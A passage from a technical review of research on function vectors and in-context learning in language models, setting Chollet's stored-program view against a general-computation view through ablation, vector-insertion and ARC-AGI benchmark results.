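Chollet and colleagues also suspect that models had become familiar with ARC itself. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colours for those numbers, but the prompt gave the grids only as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they helped, which Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure.

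*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) extends the stored-program reading from answers to methods of reasoning. Chollet co-founded the foundation and designs its benchmarks. The paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then need little adaptation for a new puzzle, because it would have practised on something close to it. The paper keeps the older view that base models, which answer without first reasoning at length, are limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval".

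The new benchmark consists of small games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that solving it "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of games, would require the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. Because the games were new, it is hard to describe this as fetching a stored program for the game. It fits well with Chollet's idea of writing a new program at test time.

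Mathematics is a harder case for this view. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The models had no existing proof to retrieve. Mathematics meets both of Chollet's conditions, since the training data contains a great deal of it and Lean checks every step. But if those conditions allow for a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859, they exclude little.

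The ARC Prize team's claim that AI systems can't adapt to novelty is now much narrower than it was in 2023. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the organisers now hold that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. They attribute the Riemann proof and success on ARC-AGI-3 to the same set of abilities: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They call the remaining gap an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones, and are building ARC-AGI-4 to measure it. A new benchmark is consistent with the foundation's approach, since it has always said that its benchmarks follow a moving gap between people and machines.

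### One forward pass and a system that reasons at length

Little of this progress bears directly on function vectors. A forward pass is a single run through the model's layers that produces probabilities for the next token. The 2023 experiments mostly concern the pass that produces the first token of an answer. After an insertion at layer 9 of GPT-J, the model has the remaining 19 layers to turn "big" into "small". A reasoning model makes a full pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. Deep Think's 138,000 tokens therefore required about as many passes.

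A system can therefore do things that no single pass can do. A processor has a fixed set of simple instructions, but people can still write new programs for it by arranging those instructions in a new order. Similarly, each pass of a language model might only retrieve and blend stored programs, while a long chain of passes solves a problem nobody has solved before. The Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI systems only retrieve, but Chollet doesn't make that claim, and the proof doesn't show what happens in one pass.

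Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the system around the model. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at the same reasoning setting, scored 62.7% when it carried forward only its own notes and 98.6% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and compressing long histories. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents that tested guesses about a game's rules and recorded the results in files. The agents learned each game only through those files and their context, with no training on the test games, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

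Lambert's disagreement with Chollet matters here. If a separate evaluator guided o3's search, the ability to deal with new problems could lie outside the language model. If a single model writes the whole chain, its forward passes also determine what to try next and when to give up. Chollet could reply that these choices come from stored programs too, which the model acquired by training on worked reasoning. That reply is coherent, but the stored programs would then include general strategies for working out new ones, and the two readings would be much closer than they sound.

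### What could turn out to be false

Chollet's account does make predictions about a single forward pass. If a prompt demonstrates a rule that training never covered and that doesn't lie between rules it did cover, the model should fail when it has to answer in one pass. More demonstrations shouldn't help much, because they can only narrow down which program to fetch. A model that reliably learned such rules in one pass would refute the view in its strict form. But the experimenter has to establish beforehand that the rule is new. Otherwise a defender can nearly always suggest afterwards that the model already had something similar, since the view allows it millions of stored programs and everything between them.

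If a function vector is only the address of a stored program, it also shouldn't carry the content of a task. Suppose a prompt pairs invented words with arbitrary numbers, such as "blick → 7, dax → 2". No stored program contains these pairs. If a vector from this prompt made the model answer "7" to "blick →" in a new prompt without examples, the vector itself must have held the pair.

Interpolation is a separate claim. If it holds, prompts that ask for the same task in different words should produce vectors that are close together, and small changes to a vector should change the model's behaviour gradually. A vector halfway between two tasks should often produce something sensible in between. If it produced nonsense, or if the model switched abruptly from one task to the other, models might still store programs, but as separate entries rather than points on a continuous surface.

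Finally, if this view is right, larger base models should not get much better at new tasks just by being larger. Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the base models of March 2026 still did poorly on the original puzzles from 2019. A base model that solved those puzzles without writing out any reasoning would be evidence against his position, unless it had trained on many similar puzzles. Such training would be difficult to rule out, given Gemini's use of green and magenta.

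## The view that the vectors show general computation

Todd and colleagues also describe a function vector as a rudimentary function reference. In programming, a function reference is a value that a program can store or pass around and later use to call a procedure. On the general-computation reading, the demonstrations lead the model to form such a reference, and the later layers apply the function it refers to.

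### Functions as values

Simple programs treat numbers and text as data, and procedures as fixed instructions that act on them. It is often useful to treat procedures as data too. Python's sorting routine, for example, accepts another function as an input:

> sorted(words, key=len)

This sorts a list of words by length, because "len" is a function that returns a word's length. If the programmer replaces it with a function that returns the last letter, the same routine sorts by last letter. Without function references, every combination of list operation and function would need its own routine, so ten operations and 100 functions would require 1,000 routines instead of 110. Todd and colleagues trace the idea to the lambda calculus, a formal system for defining and applying functions that Alonzo Church described in 1936, and to Scheme, a programming language from 1975.

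A language model could reuse mechanisms in the same way. One mechanism would turn demonstrations into a reference and another would apply it, so the model wouldn't need a separate route from demonstrations to answers for every task. The 2023 results fit this picture. In GPT-J, mostly the same attention heads had the largest effects across tasks. A reference should also keep its meaning wherever a program passes it, and the antonym vector still produced opposites when Todd and colleagues inserted it into ordinary sentences.

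The split that Hendel and colleagues made between forming θ and applying it supports a similar picture. In learning theory, the set of functions that a learner can choose from is called a hypothesis class. For a linear classifier, h(x; θ) = θ · x, each setting of θ gives a different function. For a language model, they propose the class

H = {f(·; θ)}

in which the later layers, f, are the same for every task and only the task vector changes.

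Unlike a catalogue of programs, which is limited to its entries, a linear classifier works with any parameter values θ, including ones nobody has used before. If task vectors are similar, unfamiliar demonstrations could produce a θ that never arose in training, and the later layers could still apply it. But Hendel and colleagues tested only familiar tasks, and a hypothesis class can also be a fixed list, with θ identifying an item on it. Their experiments support a split between forming a summary of the task and applying it, but both readings require that split.

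### Opposites and other cycles

Todd and colleagues wanted to rule out a simpler explanation, that function vectors are offsets like the one that turns "king" into "queen". If so, later attention heads would bring "big" into the last arrow's vector, the function vector would add a fixed offset, and the sum would decode as "small".

Opposites are the counterexample, because no offset except zero can work in both directions. In symbols, with w and w′ for the two words and v for the offset:

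w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

so w + 2v = w, which means that v = 0 and w = w′.

The offset still fails if the sum only has to be closer to the right word than to the original one. The same offset would have to move "hot" more than halfway to "cold" and "cold" more than halfway to "hot", and those are opposite directions.

The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. Adding an offset for "next day" seven times should lead back to the starting day, so 7v = 0. Todd and colleagues extracted one vector for "next item" and one for "previous item" from prompts that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. These are some of the outputs they report from GPT-J:

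| Query | No vector | "Next" vector | "Previous" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

The model has to go forward through most of the alphabet and then jump back to the start, which no constant step can do. These are selected examples, but accuracy also rose well above the zero-shot level on both tasks, in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2.

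This is Todd and colleagues' strongest argument against offsets, although Dong, Jiang and colleagues later found two-way mappings that a single vector could not handle (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

### Rebuilding a vector from its vocabulary

A function vector might also work by making a set of words more likely. The vector for capital cities decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so perhaps it just makes all capitals more likely, and the model selects the right one using information it has stored about the country.

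Todd and colleagues' substitute vectors, which they built to match the words that the originals decode to, were a test of this idea. They found each substitute by optimisation:

v̂ = the v that minimises CE(Q, D(v))

Here Q is the original's decoded distribution, D(v) is the substitute's, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between them. The antonym substitutes fell short of the original, and so did those for the other five tasks:

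| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens are clearly not enough. The rebuilt vectors had low accuracy even though they matched the target distributions almost perfectly. Capital cities are a partial exception, perhaps because 100 tokens cover many of the possible answers.

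The results for the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-J's vectors have only a few thousand entries, so a vector that exactly reproduced all 50,000 probabilities would have to be nearly the same as the original, except in properties that decoding discards, such as length. That would explain why the rebuilt French vector worked almost as well as the original. The rebuilt vectors for other tasks may have failed because they still differed slightly from the originals or had the wrong length. For capital cities, matching more of the vocabulary lowered accuracy, but both accuracy figures varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points.

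A simpler measurement in the same paper is more convincing. Todd and colleagues recorded which tokens gained the most probability when they inserted a vector. With the capital-city vector and the query "South Africa", the largest gain went to "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", whose log probability rose by 4.7, or about a 110-fold increase in probability. The log probability of "London", one of the words the vector itself decodes to, rose by only 1.3. With the query "Syria", the largest gain went to "Damascus". With the antonym vector and the query "static", the probabilities of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" rose, while those of "counterpart" and "destroy" hardly changed. The vector's effect depends on the query, as one would expect if it makes the later layers apply a function.

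### Early and late layers

In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy falls sharply when researchers insert a function vector after layer 48. Todd and colleagues argue that a simple offset would not behave like this. The residual stream carries an added vector forward to the end of the model, so an offset that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" should work just as well in the last few layers. If a function vector works only when many layers follow it, non-linear steps in those layers must be performing the task.

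One mechanism in language models does behave like an offset, and it operates in the later layers. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used the logit lens to follow the last token's vector through GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, as the model answered a question about the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19.

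The switch came from the output of the feed-forward network at layer 19. When Merullo and colleagues added that output to a vector that decoded to "China", the result decoded to "Beijing". They also tested it on nonsense prompts that repeated a country's name among random words, so that the model would be about to predict the name again. Replacing the feed-forward outputs in the last few layers with the saved vector made the capital the top answer 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalising vector put words into lower case, as expected of an offset.

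This mechanism didn't appear for relations in which several inputs share an answer, such as people and their nationalities. It also seems to be specific to recalling things from training. When the researchers removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, its accuracy at capitalising a colour word fell to 1%. Accuracy fell much less when the model only had to copy the word from the prompt.

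The two mechanisms could be stages of one process. Merullo and colleagues found that the switch to the answer happened roughly two-thirds of the way through the models they studied, about where function vectors lose their effect. A function vector might cause a later feed-forward network to add the appropriate offset, though neither group tested this. If so, the vector would have to be present before that network runs.

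However, the layer argument has a weakness, because late layers can use a task vector if it is the right one. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them from prompts with demonstrations. They left the model's weights unchanged, added a vector at one layer and adjusted its entries to make the correct answers more likely. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 37.3% for function vectors. The trained vectors were less accurate at later layers but still worked to some extent.

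Yang and colleagues also found that later layers act on these vectors in a largely linear way. Using film reviews that the model had to label "positive" or "negative", they fitted a single matrix to predict how an inserted vector would change the final layer's output. A vector rebuilt from that matrix worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. The matrix mainly rotated early vectors towards the answer words and stretched late ones. This suggests that function vectors may also fail in late layers because they point in the wrong direction and too few layers remain to apply this linear rotation.

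But a linear account can easily explain the film review results. The same push towards "positive" and "negative" can help with every review, since how the model processes the review can determine which of the two words it outputs. A constant push doesn't fit the results for capital cities, because the words that gained most differed between South Africa and Syria. The loss of effect in late layers by itself is therefore weak evidence of non-linear computation. The results for opposites and individual queries are better evidence.

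### Why these arguments do not settle the dispute

All three arguments are against word-vector offsets, but the vector programs that Chollet describes are non-linear too. A stored program for opposites could turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Its key wouldn't have to resemble a list of possible answers and would have to arrive before the layers that run the program.

The term "function reference" doesn't distinguish the readings either, because programming languages differ in what a reference can refer to. In C, a function pointer holds the address of a function that the programmer wrote in advance. The program can choose among these functions while it runs, but it ordinarily can't create new ones. In Scheme, a program can read the number 37, create a function that adds 37 to its input even if nobody wrote "add 37" in advance, and pass that function to other parts of the program.

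Chollet's program keys are like C pointers, except that points between two stored programs can also run. The strong form of the general-computation reading requires that demonstrations can produce a function the model didn't already have, much as a Scheme program can create new functions while it runs. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers "a specific procedure", which could be either a stored function or a new one. Their experiments used antonyms, capitals, translations and other tasks that a model would have seen many times in training.

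Capital cities are an especially unhelpful example for this dispute. The model can't work out the capital of Mongolia from "France → Paris" by general reasoning, so it must have stored that fact. The dispute is about whether it also stored a procedure specific to naming capitals.

The same ten attention heads matter for many tasks, and one could argue that this makes a separate, unrelated program for each task unlikely. The overlap is reasonable evidence about how the model passes on task information, but shared heads could still deliver the keys to many separate programs, just as a computer uses the same wires to fetch every program in its memory.

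### A general operation for searching lists

A better reply is that researchers have found a general operation inside a model. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items followed by a question, such as which item was a fruit. Some attention heads at the last token attended mainly to the correct item. These heads derive a vector from the last token and compare it with a vector from each position. The researchers thought the last token's vector might represent the criterion "is this a fruit?".

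They saved that vector from 79 heads and copied it into a run with a different list and a question about vehicles. The model then chose the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. The two lists had no items in common, so the copied vectors were not simply carrying the first answer. The procedure worked 80% of the time even when the first list contained no fruit. It also worked across languages and list formats.

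Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the item's own vector supplied the other half of the comparison. They swapped the vector that these heads derived from the fruit with the one they derived from an unrelated item, and the model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

The same heads also worked for some other criteria. The researchers identified them using questions about types of object, but the heads worked nearly as well for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%) and barely for rhymes (4%). Disabling these heads in ordinary runs reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions it had previously answered correctly, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%.

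The model seems to have one operation that takes the criterion as an input. This closely resembles the "filter" operation in many programming languages, which takes a list and a function that returns true or false for each item. It is hard to reconcile with separate stored programs for finding fruit, vehicles and actors.

Copying the criterion had almost no effect when the question came before the list, apparently because the model had already marked the matching items as it read them. Counting the matching items depended much less on these heads, since accuracy stayed at about 90% without them. The heads that make up function vectors had almost no effect on the search, with a success rate of 0.2%. The experiment shows that a language model can contain general machinery, but function vectors do not appear to be part of this particular machinery.

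Chollet could also count the filter as one stored program that takes "fruit" as an input, just as a program for rewriting poems takes "Shakespeare". That would be consistent with his essay, but it would give up the idea that models store a separate program for each task. The remaining dispute would be whether a model can form a criterion or a function that it didn't acquire in training.

### Where the readings make different predictions

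The readings differ more clearly on six questions:

| Question | Stored-program reading | General-computation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do models rely on these vectors in ordinary use? | They need some kind of key, but it could be spread over many internal states | They should, since the vectors are part of the mechanism |
| Do demonstrations select a task or teach one? | They select a stored program or a blend of several | They can also teach a new function |
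| What happens on unfamiliar tasks? | The model fails unless the task lies between stored ones | The model can work out the rule, which is called function induction |
| What happens when researchers combine vectors? | A blend gives behaviour somewhere between the two tasks | Vectors for two operations can produce a function that performs both |
| How much can a vector hold? | Enough to locate a program | Enough to specify a function that the model has not stored |
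| Does the vector depend on the prompt's format? | Different formats can lead to slightly different programs | The same function should have much the same vector in any format |

Both readings could be right, each for different prompts. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes between retrieving a task seen in training and generalising to one outside it, and treats these as two modes of the same kind of model.

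Some early results fit poorly with the general-computation reading. Dong and colleagues argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones, which would limit the functions it can specify. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. This is also a problem for Chollet's account, since he expects prompts that ask for the same thing in different ways to lead to nearby points.

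## Whether models depend on these vectors in ordinary use

Inserting a function vector can make a model perform a task, but that doesn't show that the model uses such a vector when the demonstrations are in its prompt. Later attention heads can still read the demonstrations directly, so the vector might have only a small effect on the model's output.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a function vector raised Gemma 2 2B's zero-shot accuracy on patterns of the form ABB from 11% to 88.5%. A random vector of the same length achieved almost nothing, so the vector's content matters. But the experiment added the function vector at 25 times its extracted size. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its attention heads, which may explain part of that factor. Even so, a model that responds to a vector at high strength may not rely on it at its usual strength.

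Both readings require that the model rely on the vector, whether as the key to a stored program or as part of a general mechanism. If models mostly did not use these vectors, the vectors would be useful for steering a model but poor evidence about in-context learning.

Hendel and colleagues' conflict test doesn't show whether models depend on these vectors in ordinary use, because it replaced one task with another. A more direct test is to leave the demonstrations unchanged, disable the attention heads that supply the vector, and see whether the model can still do the task.

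### Disabling the heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They asked whether in-context learning depends more on function-vector heads or on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the prompt.

They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used, averaged over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each and ten demonstrations per prompt. For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens, repeated the sequence, and measured how much attention the head paid to the right place in the first copy:

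S = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 50

Here r′ᵢ is a token in the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that followed it in the first copy, and a is the attention weight between them. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and normalised it to between 0 and 1.

Each group was the top 2% of heads on one of the two scores, or about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B. The groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

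Yin and Steinhardt disabled a head by replacing its output with the average of that output over their tasks. This keeps whatever the head adds on every task and removes what varies, including information about which task the prompt shows. They disabled between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations. They selected the heads using scores from 26 of the 37 tasks and measured accuracy on the other 11 plus eight new ones, so that no task was used for both.

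| Heads disabled | Effect on accuracy with demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Large drop |
| Induction heads | Smaller drop, but worse than disabling random heads |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top 2% of induction heads | Still a large drop |
| Induction heads, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same as disabling random heads |

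The last row is the most important. Earlier studies had disabled induction heads, seen few-shot accuracy fall, and concluded that induction drives in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt think much of that effect came from heads that were both induction and function-vector heads. When the top function-vector heads were left intact, disabling a fifth of a larger model's heads, chosen for their high induction scores, hurt performance no more than disabling random ones.

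The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened as models grew. The pattern held when the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of another random head.

The older work also defined in-context learning differently, as predicting the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Predicting text better with more context and learning a task from examples seem to be different abilities.

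This is good evidence that larger models need these heads. It is slightly weaker evidence that the models need the function vector, because disabling a head also removes any information it carries about the particular query. A stricter test would replace each head's output with its average output for the same task. If accuracy didn't drop, that would show that the models need only the task information from these heads.

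The two kinds of test can give different results, as they did for Pythia 2.8B. In most of the models, adding a function vector to shuffled-label prompts recovered most of the accuracy that correct demonstrations gave. In Pythia 2.8B it didn't, even though disabling the function-vector heads reduced that model's performance. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the cause is the model's unusually small heads, which each produce 80 numbers, compared with 128 in models of similar size.

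### Other ablation studies

The main result has held up in newly trained models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the procedure in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), using three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary transformer, one started training with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one ran a block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so how much a model depends on function-vector heads varies with its design.

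*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also found function-vector heads causally important for tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. In an ordinarily trained model, disabling just two previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, brought accuracy close to zero. Those two heads probably help link each input with its output rather than contain the task, and the later steps fail without that link. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that a head is part of the process, but the task may be represented elsewhere.

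Testing a group of heads only as a whole can also make them seem unimportant when their effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Among the heads most sensitive to the labels, some supported the right answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one combination, disabling the writers typically cut the odds of the right answer by about 22%, disabling the cancellers raised them by about 33%, and disabling both changed almost nothing.

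However, these models barely beat chance, scoring between 55% and 61% when guessing would get about half right. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy on one of the two rule types went up. Wang also selected heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so the split may not apply to their function-vector heads. Even so, a null result from ablating a group of heads can hide large effects that cancel each other out.

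### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight of the released training checkpoints for each of the seven Pythia model sizes. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or dipped slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising gradually until the end of training.

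Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, and kept improving for thousands of steps before function-vector heads had properly emerged. The models must therefore have had some other way of learning from demonstrations, at least for easier tasks, and come to depend on function-vector heads later.

Many of the strongest function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, they scored about as high on induction as the heads that specialize in it, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

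Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simple early version of the function-vector mechanism, which replaces it because it works better. Or the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided among several functions. They lean towards the first, since function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still matter a great deal. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

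This history could support either reading. Induction works on random tokens, so it is a general operation rather than a stored task, and function-vector heads that develop from it might be general too. But a model should also take longer to learn many stored programs than to learn a copying rule, so one would expect a late, gradual rise if the heads held stored programs.

### Selecting heads by how far they depart from normal

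Todd and colleagues' method for finding the heads is slow because it requires a separate intervention for every head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses a faster method, which is to work out what a head usually adds at a given token and then look for heads that depart from this on the task's prompts.

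The usual contribution, which they call the mean field, comes from a sample of up to two million tokens of web text:

ẑₛ = Σ Pₛₜ v(cₜ), summed over tokens t

Here s is the token at the current position, such as a colon, and Pₛₜ is the average attention that the head pays from s to token t. The vector cₜ is the average internal representation of t, and v converts it into what the head would pass on. On prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", the head's departure from normal is

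r = (average output at the final colon) − ẑ for a colon

The method selects the ten heads with the longest r vectors and sums those vectors to get the function vector. Once the web-text averages have been computed, it needs one forward pass per prompt and no shuffled-label prompts.

Adler and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, extracting each vector from 20 word pairs and testing it on 40 others, with three different splits. Because one can choose heads by either method and then add up either their average outputs or their departures from normal, there are four combinations. These are the zero-shot accuracies for Gemma 2 2B:

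| Task | Causal heads, average output | Causal heads, departure | Mean-field heads, average output | Mean-field heads, departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital cities | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

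Neither way of choosing heads was better overall. The mean-field heads failed completely on capitals and currencies, and the causal heads did badly on translation. Subtracting the usual output never hurt with the causal heads and never helped with the mean-field heads. The best recipe used causal heads and subtracted the usual output. It averaged 58% over the six tasks, against 38% for Todd and colleagues' original recipe. In GPT-J, the methods had four to seven of their ten heads in common and performed about equally well.

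In Gemma, the two methods selected only two or three of the same heads out of ten, yet both produced good vectors for antonyms and the past tense. So a working vector doesn't show which heads an ordinary run depends on. The mean-field heads were mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the causal heads in layers 12 to 15. The later heads might be using the earlier heads' output, in which case disabling either set should hurt performance. If the two sets produce the same result independently, disabling one might have little effect.

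Adler and colleagues also ran a much less targeted ablation, replacing every head's output with its predicted usual contribution. In Gemma, this made the correct answer to few-shot prompts tens of millions of times less likely, while the next word of ordinary web text became about ten times less likely. In-context learning clearly depends on heads departing from their usual behaviour, but this ablation removes every departure at once, so it doesn't show which ones matter.

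GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the study, behaved differently. With the departure vector for capital cities, it named a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector also favoured capitals that had not appeared in any of the prompts. In this model it seems to work as a list of likely answers, the simple explanation that Todd and colleagues' results for GPT-J had counted against. Findings may therefore not carry over between the smallest models and larger ones.

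### How closely a vector reproduces the effect of demonstrations

If the vector held everything the model takes from its demonstrations, inserting it should give the same probabilities as the demonstrations do. Matching the top answer is a weaker result. For example, if a model labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.9 when given demonstrations and 0.6 when given the vector, the top answer is the same, but the vector lacks some of what the model took from the demonstrations.

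Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measure what is missing with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

d = average over queries of Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c)), summed over the labels c

P is the distribution with demonstrations, and Q is the distribution with the vector. A perfect match gives 0, and the film review gives about 0.23. They compute it over the labels that the task allows, such as "positive" and "negative", rather than the model's whole vocabulary.

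Vectors with a lower divergence generally gave higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. But the vectors fell well short of the demonstrations even on top answers. These are average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification datasets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 66.8% |
| Task vector | 70.8% |
| Linear task vector | 75.5% |
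| 30 demonstrations | 82.7% |

The function vector recovered about a sixth of what the demonstrations added, and the task vector recovered a little under two-fifths. The result for function vectors may be somewhat understated, because Kwon and colleagues used ten heads, and using the same proportion of heads as Todd and colleagues would have given more than 20.

The linear task vector, their own method, had the lowest divergence on all eight datasets. It multiplies the model's final-layer state for each query by a matrix, which has about 17 million entries in this model, so every query gets a different addition. When they instead added one fixed vector at the final layer, the divergence rose from 0.147 to 0.694 and accuracy fell to 55.7%, below the model's unaided score. A fixed vector added there has no later layers to act through, so it can only push every query in the same direction. This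 result agrees with the earlier evidence that function vectors need later layers to make their effect depend on the query.

So an extracted vector reproduces neither the full distribution over labels nor all of the top answers. It also falls short on tasks that need longer outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even the best version of the linear method scored 28.6%, compared with 49.7% with demonstrations.

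Either the model gets more information from its demonstrations than a single vector holds, or the extraction methods lose some of the information. The second explanation has some support, because the vectors that Yang and colleagues trained directly did far better than extracted ones in the same model. But training can find a vector that the model never produces by itself, so those results don't show what happens in an ordinary run.

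### The range of models tested

Researchers have inserted vectors into much larger models than they have disabled heads in:

| Study | Intervention | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Inserting vectors | Llama 2 70B |
| Kwon and colleagues | Inserting vectors | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Adler and colleagues | Inserting vectors | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Disabling heads | Llama 2 7B |
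| Kapl and colleagues | Disabling heads | 3 billion parameters |
| Wang | Disabling heads | Pythia 1.4B |

The evidence that models need function-vector heads therefore covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters. The dependence grew with size up to that point, so it may well continue in larger models, but there are reasons for caution. Function vectors failed to transfer in Gemma 3, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found searching through lists were not the function-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues also extract "concept vectors" from yet another set of heads.

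No one appears to have published a test of either kind on a current frontier model. Outside researchers can't run one because it requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide for their best models.

Reasoning models are another gap in the evidence. Kwon and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, among other models, which can reason at length before it answers, but their main tests looked only at a one-token label. A model that first writes "each word is paired with its opposite" has put the task into its own text, where later tokens can attend to it. It might then need the vector much less, or it might form a similar vector from the written rule. Researchers could test this by disabling the function-vector heads in an open reasoning model and checking whether accuracy recovers when the model writes out its steps.

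## Whether demonstrations select a known task or teach a new one

Disabling function-vector heads makes models of up to 7 billion parameters much worse at learning from demonstrations, but that doesn't show what the demonstrations contribute. They might identify a task the model already knows or supply a mapping it didn't have. Pan, Gao and colleagues call the first task recognition and the second task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023).

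In task recognition, the demonstrations identify a task that the model learned in training. A prompt with film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" looks like sentiment classification, so the model can apply what it learned about sentiment in training. In task learning, the model learns from the demonstrations how inputs map to outputs. If a prompt marks good reviews "7" and bad ones "3", the model can't have learned in training which number means what, so it has to infer this from the pairs.

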